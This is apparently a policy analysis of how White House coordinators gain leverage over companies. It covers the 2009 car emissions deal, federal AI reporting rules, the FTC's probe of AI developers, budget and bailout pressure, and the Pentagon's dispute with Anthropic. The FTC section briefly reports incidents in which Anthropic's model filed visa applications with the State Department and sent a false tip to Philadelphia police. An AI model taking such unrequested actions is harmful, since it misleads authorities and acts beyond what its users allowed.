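A coordinator who can get all of a company's opponents to agree can offer it one settlement in place of several disputes. The company may be dealing with two federal agencies, a state regulator and its own lawsuits, and none of those opponents can settle on behalf of the others.

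### The 2009 car deal

Carol Browner did all of this in the first months of 2009. No other coordinator without statutory power has had as much success with private companies. She had run the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for eight years under Bill Clinton. Barack Obama put her in charge of a new White House Office of Energy and Climate Change, a job that needed no Senate confirmation and carried no regulatory power.

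*The Obama Administration's National Auto Policy* (Freeman, 2011), published in the Harvard Environmental Law Review, gives the fullest account of the deal. Jody Freeman, the law professor who wrote with Rossi about coordination, worked in Browner's office in 2009 and 2010. According to *Obama Car Emission Standards* on her website, she led the process that produced the new standards. She therefore knows the negotiations from the inside and has good reason to view them favorably, but reporters and the companies' own letters confirm much of her account.

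Carmakers had faced growing pressure since 2002, when California passed a law requiring its Air Resources Board to limit greenhouse gases from new cars. The Clean Air Act lets only California set its own vehicle standards if EPA grants it a waiver, and other states can then adopt them. California requested the waiver in 2005. EPA had granted all the state's earlier requests for more than three decades, according to Sierra Club's *Did California Trump the Clean Car Rollback?*, but it refused this one. Carmakers had meanwhile sued to block the limits, arguing that they were in effect fuel economy rules, which only the federal government may set.

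In April 2007 the Supreme Court strengthened California's position with its ruling in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, a challenge by several states and environmental groups to EPA's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The Court ruled 5–4 that these gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. EPA therefore had to decide whether they endanger public health or welfare, or give a reason grounded in the Act for not deciding. If it found a danger, it had to set standards.

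Under George W. Bush, EPA's staff drafted a notice concluding that greenhouse gases were dangerous. Stephen Johnson, the head of EPA, sent it to the White House office that reviews regulations. Officials there at first refused to open it, because accepting it would have made it a public document, and later asked him to withdraw it. Freeman (2021) points out in *The Environmental Protection Agency's Role in U.S. Climate Policy* that Johnson had the legal power to issue the notice as his staff had written it. He instead published a version that disowned their work. White House influence over an agency can block action as well as prompt it, and blocking is probably easier because nobody has to write a rule.

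Carmakers could not count on that protection under Obama, who had promised during his campaign to reconsider both the waiver and the finding of danger. California and 13 other states were ready to enforce their own limits. "California had a gun to their heads", a former member of Obama's transition team said in the Los Angeles Times' *The road to new fuel economy standards was not smooth*. The newspaper traces the talks to an August 2008 meeting at a hotel near Los Angeles airport, prompted by a Toyota executive's phone call, where executives of General Motors, Ford, Toyota and Honda met environmentalists and California's regulators. So some of the industry was looking for a way out of the dispute before Browner was appointed.

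Formal negotiations began in February 2009. Tankersley (2009), in *Ford's last-minute cold feet put emissions deal at risk*, describes how carmakers came one at a time through April to the office building beside the White House. Officials told each company that the government would set non-negotiable national limits and that the company should explain what it needed to meet them. Freeman observes that the industry might have united to argue that a recession was the wrong time for stricter rules. Meeting the companies separately probably made uniting harder.

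The officials did bargain over the design of the standards, offering targets that varied with the type of vehicle, so that a company selling many pickup trucks and SUVs would face a lower average than one selling small cars. Executives told the Los Angeles Times that this persuaded the industry. Even so, two days before the announcement, a Ford executive phoned to say that the company had redone its calculations and might not survive the deal. White House officials went back over the figures with Ford and pressed it to stay. Ford agreed, and on 19 May Obama announced the agreement, which ten carmakers supported.

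### What each side gave and got

Two agencies wrote the rules, each under its own law. EPA used the Clean Air Act to set the first national greenhouse gas limits for cars, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Transportation Department, set fuel economy standards under the Energy Policy and Conservation Act. They issued the rules jointly so that a company could satisfy both with the same fleet. Joint rules were unusual, making up 3.9 percent of all federal rules in 2010, according to Freeman and Rossi.

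EPA was to grant California its waiver, which preserved the state's legal right to set standards. In return, California agreed to treat any car company that met the federal limits as meeting its own through model year 2016. The carmakers dropped their lawsuits against California and promised not to challenge the federal rules. They gained a single national standard, more time to comply than California would have allowed, and at least a temporary end to a thirty-year fight over fuel economy.

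The announced standard was an average of 35.5 miles per gallon by 2016, up from about 25. EPA's actual limit was 250 grams of carbon dioxide per mile, which is equivalent to about 35.5 miles per gallon because burning a gallon of gasoline releases about 8,887 grams. Companies could earn credit for other improvements, such as air conditioners that leaked less, so the cars did not have to reach 35.5 on fuel economy alone. NHTSA's standard for 2016 was about 34.1 miles per gallon. The White House estimated that the new rules, together with those Congress had approved in 2007, would add $1,300 to the price of a car.

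Companies, trade associations and California officials sent letters to the agency heads rather than signing a contract. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, notes that the letters were not legally binding. The parties protected themselves by attaching conditions to their commitments. For example, the letter from the Association of International Automobile Manufacturers (2009), a group of mostly foreign carmakers, said the association would pause its lawsuits once the agencies announced that they intended to write the rules, dismiss the suits only after California had changed its regulations, and not challenge the federal rules if the agencies adopted them substantially as described.

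The order of events meant that no party had to give up everything at once, and a party that broke its word risked losing what the others had promised. The association also stated that the results of the rulemaking were "not pre-determined", which mattered legally because an agency that has made up its mind before hearing public comments can lose in court. EPA granted the waiver at the end of June 2009, and the agencies issued the final joint rule on 1 April 2010.

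### How much of it was Browner's doing

The deal counts as steering only if it changed what the carmakers would have built. Yandle (2009), in *America's New Fuel Economy Cartel*, argued that the new standards roughly matched what the 2007 rules already required for 2020. If so, the deal brought the same mileage forward by about four years. That is a real change for an industry that plans its models years ahead, but much smaller than the rise from 25 to 35.5 miles per gallon suggests. California would also have forced some of the improvement in the states that follow its rules. Freeman replies that a national standard cut total emissions by more than those states could have alone.

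Critics argued that General Motors and Chrysler signed because they depended on federal rescue money. The House Oversight Committee's *Did Auto Bailout Quid Pro Quo Pave the Way for Emissions Agreement* sets out the Republican complaint, including a participant's account that Browner had imposed a vow of silence on the talks. The bailouts do not explain why Ford, Toyota and Honda, which took none of that money, also signed. In 2011, when the industry was in better financial health, carmakers agreed to further standards aiming at 54.5 miles per gallon by 2025. They bargained harder that time and won a slower start for trucks and a midterm review, but they still preferred one national rule to a fight with California.

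Browner credited the statute. When members of Congress tried to strip EPA of its authority over greenhouse gases in early 2010, she warned that without it "there is no car rule", as Streetsblog LA's *Obama Adviser* (2010) reported. Her other large project in the same months, a climate bill, offers a rough comparison. It passed the House by 219 votes to 212 and died in the Senate by spring 2010. Freeman (2021) records the explanations people gave for its failure, including that Browner lacked influence in the West Wing and was the wrong messenger to Congress.

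The same official thus succeeded where agencies had legal power and failed where they did not. The comparison is imperfect, since persuading ten companies that wanted a truce is easier than winning sixty Senate votes. Coordinators can also weaken the agencies they depend on. Lisa Jackson, who ran EPA, had accepted her job without knowing that Browner would lead on climate, and Freeman writes that the arrangement limited Jackson's influence.

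### Reporting on large AI training runs

In October 2023, Joe Biden's White House tried to use an existing law to gain power over frontier developers through Executive Order 14110. The order relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information from companies, by subpoena if necessary, to carry out the act's purposes. The Commerce Department had used it for years to survey industries that supply the military. Biden gave the department 90 days to start using it on AI developers.

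The order used the amount of computing that went into training to decide which companies had to report, because the rule had to apply before anyone knew what their models could do. Until Commerce wrote a better definition, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). Outside estimates put GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at about a fifth of that, so the threshold was aimed mainly at the next generation. A much lower threshold of 10²³ applied to models trained mostly on biological data such as DNA sequences, because officials worried that these might help someone make a weapon.

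Companies developing or planning to develop such a model had to report their training activities, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how they protected the weights from theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something dangerous. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were. A cluster of that size running at full capacity would pass the 10²⁶ threshold in under twelve days.

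The White House announced in January 2024 that Commerce had begun to compel reports. In September, Commerce proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports and estimated that it would cover no more than about 15 companies. Commerce had not finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement. The Defense Production Act still provides the power to compel reports as long as Congress keeps renewing it, so a later president could tell Commerce to require them again.

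This was a fairly clear case of borrowed power, because White House staff designed the demand and an agency with statutory authority made it binding. The demand probably changed little about how companies built models, because the order did not require developers to run any particular test or hold back a model that did badly. A company that ran fewer tests had fewer results to report. The government gained information that it could have used later to write rules or prepare for a dangerous release.

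Critics also challenged the order's legal basis, arguing that Congress had meant the act to secure supplies for national defense, not to monitor a commercial product in peacetime. The government could reply that advanced AI matters to defense and that it was only asking companies for information. No court ruled on the argument before the order was revoked.

Unlike Browner, Biden's advisers had no settlement to offer. The companies were not trying to escape a stricter state regime or end a lawsuit, and no court had required Commerce to act. A president could therefore end the program with a signature, and no company would lose a benefit it wanted to keep. The car standards lasted longer because the agencies had finished a rule, which takes another rulemaking to undo. EPA has since repealed its vehicle greenhouse gas standards, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. The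 10²⁶ threshold outlived Biden's order because California's legislature used it in SB 53 to define the models that the state law covers.

### The Federal Trade Commission's probe

The FTC is already investigating the companies that the task force wants to influence, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the task force. On 14 October 2026, the commission sent civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, to OpenAI and Anthropic, as Curi first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Curi's source also said that the commission would send demands to other AI organizations.

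Less than two weeks later, the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The demand came on the day Anthropic was pitching its stock market listing to investors, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). The commission said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

These demands carry much more force than the task force's incident directive. Under section 20 of the FTC Act, the commission can require documents, written answers and sworn testimony from anyone who may have material relevant to an unfair or deceptive practice. A company can ask the commission to narrow or withdraw a demand. If the company refuses to comply, the commission can go to a federal judge, and judges usually enforce demands that are relevant and not unreasonably burdensome. Under section 6(b), the commission can also order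 companies to file special reports without suspecting them of anything. It used this power in 2024 to study investments in AI developers and in 2025 to study companion chatbots.

The commission can ask about almost any safety practice that bears on consumers, but it can punish only some of what it learns. It can act against deception, meaning claims or omissions likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important to them. If a developer advertised that it tested every model in a sealed environment, knowing it did not, the commission would have a conventional deception case. The commission can also act against unfair practices, but it must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh.

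The recent incidents fit these tests badly. The State Department, where Anthropic's model filed visa applications, is not a consumer, and it is hard to name a customer harmed by the false tip to the Philadelphia police. The commission might do better to compare such episodes with what Anthropic had told the public about its safeguards. A drawback is that a developer that publishes detailed safety promises gives the commission more to check than one that promises nothing.

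The Federal Trade Commission cannot make a developer get approval before releasing a model. In most cases it cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court took away the commission's main way of winning money back for consumers in court.

The Federal Trade Commission's strongest tool is the settlement. A company that settles usually accepts an order lasting 20 years, and each later violation can cost it more than $50,000. Facebook accepted a privacy order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 after the commission accused it of breaking that order. The commission has also required many companies to hire outside assessors to check their data security. It could therefore require an AI developer that settled a case to submit to an outside auditor, with penalties for failing to comply,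 whereas the task force has only the companies' promise to hire one.

Such an order would have to be specific. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order telling a medical laboratory to adopt a reasonable data security program because it did not specify clearly enough what the company had to do. An order to "develop AI safely" would fail for the same reason. The FTC would need to name the tests, records or controls, and have expert staff to choose them.

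It is too early to credit the task force with any of this. The FTC began its probe in the summer, before Trump named the task force, and no public report shows that Clayton asked for the subpoenas. An earlier demand to OpenAI, in 2023, led to no public case. Anthropic has warned that the new investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. Companies selling stock have to disclose such risks, so the warning is evidence that Anthropic's lawyers take the probe seriously, not that the company has changed a model.

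### Whether the White House can direct the commission

Until 2026, a coordinator could have asked the FTC for help but had little power over its commissioners, because the FTC Act of 1914 let a president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that protection in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), after Franklin Roosevelt fired a commissioner who disagreed with him.

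Trump fired two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025 without citing any of those grounds. Slaughter received only a message that her service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Both sued. Bedoya then resigned, which ended his claim, and Slaughter won in the lower court.

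On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Slaughter in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that her protection from removal violated the separation of powers. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) explains that presidents can now dismiss the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will. The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day.

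The president can fire a commissioner, but neither Trump nor Clayton can sign a subpoena in the commission's place, because Congress gave the commission the authority to issue subpoenas and bring cases. Legal scholars have long argued over how much that matters. Elena Kagan, before she joined the Court, argued in *Presidential Administration* (2001) that when Congress gives a power to an ordinary executive agency, it usually leaves the president free to direct how the agency uses it. She made an exception for independent commissions, partly because presidents could not freely remove their members. Peter Strauss replied in *Overseer, or "The Decider"?* (2007) that presidents may oversee officials and fire them, but that the decision belongs to the official Congress named. *Slaughter* weakens that reason for Kagan's exception but does not settle her disagreement with Strauss.

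The two views now differ little in practice. In February 2025, Trump ordered independent agencies to consult the White House on their priorities and to submit significant regulations for review. The president could now immediately fire a chairman who ignored his wishes on AI. Ferguson, whom Trump chose, would probably follow those wishes without the threat of being fired.

Clayton cannot dismiss Ferguson. If they disagreed about whether to sue a developer, Clayton would have to go to Trump, and would win only if Trump cared enough to intervene. *Slaughter* has made the president's support more useful to a coordinator, but the coordinator depends on it as much as before.

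Courts can still stop an agency that uses its power for the wrong reason. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked an FTC demand for documents from Media Matters, a liberal group that had reported on ads appearing beside extremist posts on Elon Musk's platform X. The judge found that the demand was probably retaliation for speech protected by the First Amendment. A developer that had publicly criticized the administration could try the same argument against a subpoena. Closer White House involvement in the FTC's decisions makes it easier to look for a political motive.

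Presidential control can also make companies less willing to settle. A developer has less to fear from the commission if it thinks Trump will call it off, and the Bush White House's treatment of EPA in 2008 shows that this expectation can be realistic. Browner's threat was credible partly because the president wanted the rules and partly because *Massachusetts v. EPA* made it hard for EPA to do nothing.

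### A statute to play the part of the Clean Air Act

Clean air law helped Browner because it covered the whole industry, let EPA set limits on the product itself, and required the agency to act once it found a danger. It also allowed a state to set stricter standards. No existing federal statute does all of that for AI.

| Law | Who holds the power | What it could get from a developer | What it lacks |
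|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | The president, through agencies such as Commerce | Reports on training, security and test results | Safety standards, and any duty to act |
| Export Control Reform Act | Commerce | A license before foreigners can use or obtain a model | Control over purely domestic use, and any duty to act |
| FTC Act | The FTC | Documents, testimony and orders after deceptive or unfair conduct | Approval before release, and a good fit with accidents that injure no consumer |
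| State AI safety laws | State officials | Incident reports and published safety plans | Federal control, and coverage in every state |

Export control law comes closest in force. The developers sell worldwide, so a license requirement could hurt them quickly, and Commerce can impose one without first publishing a draft and taking comments. Lutnick's action against Anthropic in June showed that the department will use this power on an AI developer. But the law's purposes are national security and foreign policy. Officials could plausibly restrict a model that helps people attack computer networks. They would have more trouble using a license to make a company improve its incident records, and they could not stop a company from releasing a model only to Americans.

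Courts are now less likely to read an old statute as broadly as the Supreme Court read "air pollutant" in 2007. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. An agency that claimed a general power over AI models under a law from 1914 or 1950 would probably lose in court.

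State AI laws come closest to playing California's role in the car deal. Once New York's and Illinois's laws take effect in 2027, developers will face several sets of reporting duties and would benefit from having just one. Browner used the threat of state rules to get carmakers to negotiate, and made sure they accepted federal limits in exchange for relief from those rules. Trump's December 2025 order instead directed the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws, without asking developers for anything in return. If the department won, Clayton would have less to offer them.

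He could still try a version of Browner's bargain without new legislation. Because California can accept a federal guidance document in place of its own incident reporting requirements, the task force could ask the state to accept one strict federal standard, the companies to declare that they will follow it, and the Justice Department to leave SB 53 alone. The federal side of the bargain would be weaker than in 2009, when EPA was preparing a binding rule. The incident practices that NIST and its partners published in October are voluntary, and no federal agency has a duty to replace them with anything stronger.

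## Budgets, contracts and bailouts as leverage

Federal money can influence companies that no regulator oversees. The government funds its own agencies, buys products from private firms, and occasionally rescues companies about to fail. White House officials and their allies have tried to use all three as leverage, and the results have depended mostly on how badly the recipient needed the money.

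### The drug czar's budget power

The drug czar, who heads the Office of National Drug Control Policy, decides each year whether other agencies have requested enough money to carry out the national drug strategy. Congress gave the director this task, called budget certification, when it created the office in 1988.

By 1 July, the director tells agencies which programs to fund. Each agency sends its drug budget to the director and its own department head at the same time. The director either certifies the budget in writing or refuses and names a program or sum that would make it adequate. The 1988 act then requires the agency head to comply before sending the budget to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which assembles the president's budget. OMB makes its own decisions, which agencies can appeal to the president, and Congress decides what to appropriate. The staff who review the budgets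 give a collective opinion, not a technical analysis, according to GAO's *ONDCP Efforts to Manage the National Drug Control Budget* (1999), an audit for Congress.

In November 1997 Barry McCaffrey, a retired general who was Bill Clinton's drug czar, refused to certify the Pentagon's drug control budget for fiscal year 1999. It was the first time a drug czar had used the certification power this way, according to Government Executive's *DoD, Drug Czar in Budget Spat* (1997). The Pentagon planned to spend $809 million, and McCaffrey wanted $950 million. The extra $141 million, a small sum for a department with a budget above $250 billion, would have paid for work against coca growing in the Andes ($75 million), the National Guard ($30 million), Mexico ($24 million) and the Caribbean ($12 million).

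Defense Secretary William Cohen called the request excessive, saying Congress had not authorized the extra Andean work and the Pentagon would struggle to spend more in Mexico. McCaffrey claimed that federal law let him direct the Pentagon's drug spending, and one of his officials said the office was acting "to make a point", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Drug Czar Attacks Pentagon’s Effort in Fight*. Clinton's spokesman said the two sides would settle the matter quietly, not in the Washington Post.

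McCaffrey appealed to OMB, and in December the Pentagon agreed to add money. Clinton's budget request had $883 million for the Pentagon's drug work, including about $75 million for three of the four programs. The Pentagon also promised to shift $15 million in expected savings to the National Guard. McCaffrey therefore got about $90 million of the $141 million, or 64 percent. Congress later raised the total to $937 million, mostly through an emergency spending bill.

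Even the $90 million may overstate his influence. In September, before McCaffrey refused, the Pentagon told him that it might add drug money once it finished its overall budget. GAO also found that certification had not raised the president's proposed budget for any of the three other agencies it examined. In one case, the Department of Health and Human Services added about $192 million to its request after McCaffrey's staff drafted a refusal, but OMB then cut the proposed budget of the agency concerned from $1.63 billion to $1.36 billion.

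The drug czar had stronger formal powers. McCaffrey could move drug money from one agency to another, but only if both agency heads agreed, and his office had never done it. He could also issue notices directing how agencies spent their drug funds. He had issued none by 1999, although his officials thought that having the power made their requests more persuasive. In a 1993 audit, GAO had found that frequent disagreements strained the office's relations with three departments. Agencies later told auditors that the process helped them identify priorities, according to GAO's *Office of National Drug Control Policy* (2011), which is a useful but modest result for a statutory power.

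Budget certification works on agencies because they have to request their funding, whereas developers such as Google do not submit their safety budgets to OMB. A coordinator who could certify AI budgets might get the Commerce Department to hire more people to test models, or the FTC to hire more investigators, and developers might then take those agencies more seriously. Clayton does not have this power. Congress gave the National Cyber Director a weaker power to review agencies' cybersecurity budgets, and Clayton's say over intelligence spending does not extend to Commerce or the FTC.

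### Rescue money in 2009

The government had far more control over the car companies it rescued during the financial crisis. In December 2008, George W. Bush lent General Motors and Chrysler $17.4 billion from the fund Congress had created to stabilize the financial system. If the companies did not produce a convincing survival plan by the end of March 2009, the Treasury could demand repayment, which neither could have made.

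Barack Obama gave the decision to a task force led by Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner and Lawrence Summers, the president's chief economic aide. Steven Rattner, a private equity investor, ran its staff as a counselor to Geithner, a job that did not need Senate confirmation. In late March, Rattner asked Rick Wagoner, GM's chief executive since 2000, to step down, and Wagoner did. Obama then rejected both companies' plans and gave GM 60 days to write a better one. GM went through bankruptcy that summer. The Treasury put about $50 billion into GM altogether, received about 61 percent of the new company and replaced much of its board.

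No law let Rattner fire an executive. GM's directors could have kept Wagoner, but the company would have run out of cash within weeks. Ford, by comparison, sold cars in the same recession but had borrowed heavily from private lenders in 2006 and took no rescue loans. Its chief executive, Alan Mulally, kept his job and continued with his plan.

The task force also got GM to speed up its dealership closures, which the company had planned to spread over several years, after Rattner's team said that was too slow. In July 2010 the special inspector general for the rescue fund criticized the team for pressing for faster closures without properly weighing the jobs at stake. The episode is very clear evidence of steering because GM had already put its original plan in writing, but it also shows that a desperate company may follow poor advice.

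Kenneth Feinberg, whom newspapers called the "pay czar", had a firmer legal basis for his authority. In February 2009 Congress ordered the Treasury to set pay standards for companies that held rescue money. Geithner used that authority in June to appoint Feinberg as special master, with the power to set pay for the 25 highest earners at each of the seven companies that had received exceptional help, including AIG, Citigroup, Bank of America and GM.

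Feinberg announced his first decisions in October 2009. On average he cut the executives' cash pay by about 90 percent and their total pay by about half, and he replaced much of the cash with stock that they could not sell quickly. Companies soon found ways to avoid his limits. Citigroup sold Phibro, a commodities business where one trader was due about $100 million. Bank of America and Citigroup repaid enough money in December to end his authority over their pay.

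The inspector general concluded in January 2012 that the special master had failed to rein in excessive pay. Between 2009 and 2011 the office had approved packages worth $5 million or more for 49 people. Feinberg told the auditors that the companies had pressed him to approve enough pay to keep their executives, and that Treasury officials had wanted the companies to stay competitive so that they could repay taxpayers. A second report, in 2013, found that his successor had approved every raise the remaining companies requested. Feinberg had clear legal power, but the Treasury gave repayment priority over lower pay.

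Frontier developers do not currently need a rescue. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, although it made an operating loss. When OpenAI's finance chief suggested in November 2025 that the government might guarantee some of the industry's borrowing, Sacks replied that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". His refusal gave up a possible source of influence, probably for good reasons, since a government that owns part of a developer also profits when the developer releases products quickly. If investors did desert the industry, officials would have only days to write safety conditions into a loan, so it would help to have drafted them beforehand.

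### What federal business is worth to AI developers

The government is a small customer for most frontier developers. In mid-2025 the Pentagon awarded AI agreements worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Anthropic's ran for two years.

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $68 billion. If the Pentagon had spent the whole $200 million in one year, the money would have been 0.3 percent of revenue at that rate, or half that if spread over two years. Anthropic was much smaller when it had to decide whether to risk the contract. In February 2026 it reported revenue at an annual rate of $14 billion, so the contract was worth at most 1.4 percent of a year's revenue.

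For OpenAI, which took in about $13 billion in 2025, $200 million is about 1.5 percent of revenue. Its sales have grown since, so the share is now smaller.

| Developer | Pentagon AI agreement, if all spent in one year | Yearly revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $200 million | $68 billion (third quarter of 2026, times four) | 0.3% |
| OpenAI | $200 million | About $13 billion (2025) | 1.5% |
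| Google | $200 million | About $400 billion (parent company, 2025) | 0.05% |
| SpaceX | $200 million | About $15.5 billion (Elon Musk's forecast for 2025, before the merger with xAI) | 1.3% |

For the AI agreements, these shares are upper limits because $200 million was a ceiling. The Pentagon committed just under $2 million to OpenAI when it made the award. Civilian agencies paid even less. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to the government for $1 per agency, and Meta's Llama models were free to download. The table leaves out other federal business, such as Google's cloud services.

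SpaceX depends on federal money more than any other frontier developer does, because of its rockets. Musk said in 2025 that NASA alone would provide about $1.1 billion that year, or 7 percent of revenue, and the military buys launches too. After Musk and Trump quarreled in June 2025, Trump threatened to cancel the contracts. Officials reviewed them and concluded that the government could not do without most of them, the Wall Street Journal reported. The government would therefore have more trouble dropping SpaceX than any other developer.

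A coordinator could still use federal purchasing to add some force to a voluntary agreement, as Jimmy Carter did in 1978. Alfred Kahn, his adviser on inflation, chaired a council that published voluntary limits on wage and price increases. Carter ordered agencies not to award contracts above $5 million to companies that would not certify that they followed the limits. Unions sued, and in *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979) the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the order under a 1949 law that lets presidents set policies for economical and efficient purchasing. Prices rose 13 percent in 1979 despite the limits.

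Clayton could ask Trump for a similar order denying AI contracts to developers that break the September accord. In July 2025 Trump already told agencies to buy only language models that met his standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". Courts would probably require a closer link between the order and efficient purchasing than Carter had to show, since several of them blocked Joe Biden's attempt to require vaccinations for contractors' workers. An order about how reliably a model behaves would have a better chance in court than one about the developer's research. But judging by the numbers above, a developer facing an expensive demand could give up its federal contracts instead.

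### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon tested how far purchasing pressure can move a developer when it pushed Anthropic to relax its limits on military use.

In the fall of 2025, defense officials told Anthropic it must let the military use its model, Claude, "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI made possible. He negotiated for three months with Emil Michael, who now helps lead Clayton's task force.

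Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage or spy on military systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused, and Trump announced the government-wide ban on its products more than an hour before the deadline. Hegseth followed with his ban on contractors' dealings with the company, and he made the designation formal in early March.

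Hours after Trump's post, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Sam Altman said the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Critics said the wording mostly restated existing law, and OpenAI revised it within days. The Pentagon had lost little by dropping one supplier, but its agreement with OpenAI suggests it objected to who would set the limits as much as to the limits themselves.

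Hegseth's instruction to contractors threatened Anthropic far more than losing the contract did. Anthropic replied that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position and that Hegseth had no legal authority over contractors' other business. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the formal letter was narrower, covering only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts. Even so, Anthropic gave the courts evidence that it might lose hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in canceled contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

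Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that officials had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing the government, denied it a prior hearing and exceeded the defense procurement law they cited. She noted that the government had dropped its argument that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery, and that Hegseth had threatened to call the company essential to national security days before calling it a risk. She also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers.

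The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on supply chain security. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority pointed to restrictions built into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users wanted, and to a disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation then under way. The judges found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fitted the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

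The two courts interpreted the same events very differently. Lin emphasized that the best-documented refusals involved a health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that the limits on military use existed only in the contract. The appeals judges put more weight on the danger of relying on a supplier that might object mid-operation. That worry is reasonable for a military customer, but it would also justify simply buying from another supplier.

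On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The case was still open in mid-November, so the designation under the 2018 law remained in place.

Pressure from the government as a customer led Anthropic to give up most of its restrictions during the negotiations, but the threats of February did not get it to drop the last two. The company could hold out partly because its other business was growing so quickly, and a smaller developer might have given in. The government also weakened its position by continuing to want the product. Lin noted that officials pursued a contract after announcing the ban and were still discussing Anthropic's Mythos model for sensitive work. Four days after the appeals court's ruling, Trump accepted Anthropic's signature on the September accord.

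Other developers may have learned from the dispute that safety limits can be expensive. Anthropic warned investors in its IPO filing that its positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It also warned that government actions could cost it revenue and disrupt its business (Business Standard, 2026, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*). Unlike most companies that list such risks, Anthropic has faced a presidential order against its own products.

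The appeals court's reasoning would help a coordinator who wanted the opposite result. If the Pentagon may exclude a company for refusing a term it considers essential, it may also refuse to buy from a developer that will not hire an outside auditor. Lin's ruling suggests the Pentagon could do this lawfully by putting the term in the contract, applying it to every supplier, and not punishing anyone for objecting.

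### Land, power and permits

AI developers need electricity, sites and building permits more than they need federal customers, so help with these might win more concessions from them. Biden tried this in his last week in office, with an executive order of 14 January 2025 that offered companies leases on federal land for large AI data centers. In return, they had to meet security standards and evaluate the national security implications of the models they developed there.

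The offer came too late to be tested. In July 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order and replaced it with one that sped up permits and opened federal land to data centers without safety conditions on the models. The Energy Department has picked four of its own sites for such projects, in Idaho, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. As landlord, it could put safety conditions in those leases, and a coordinator would have to persuade only one cabinet secretary.

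As with an agency rule, officials can bargain over a lease only until they have decided, and they would find it hard to add conditions after a company had signed. Many developers can also avoid federal land altogether. For example, xAI built its first large data center in Memphis on a private site, and the county health department issued the permit for its gas turbines.

The Trump administration has shown it will trade permission for concessions. In August 2025, Nvidia, which later signed the September accord, agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from certain chip sales to China in exchange for export licenses. Trump asked for money, but he could have asked for help tracking where the chips went, which would have done more for safety.

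### Congress's own purse

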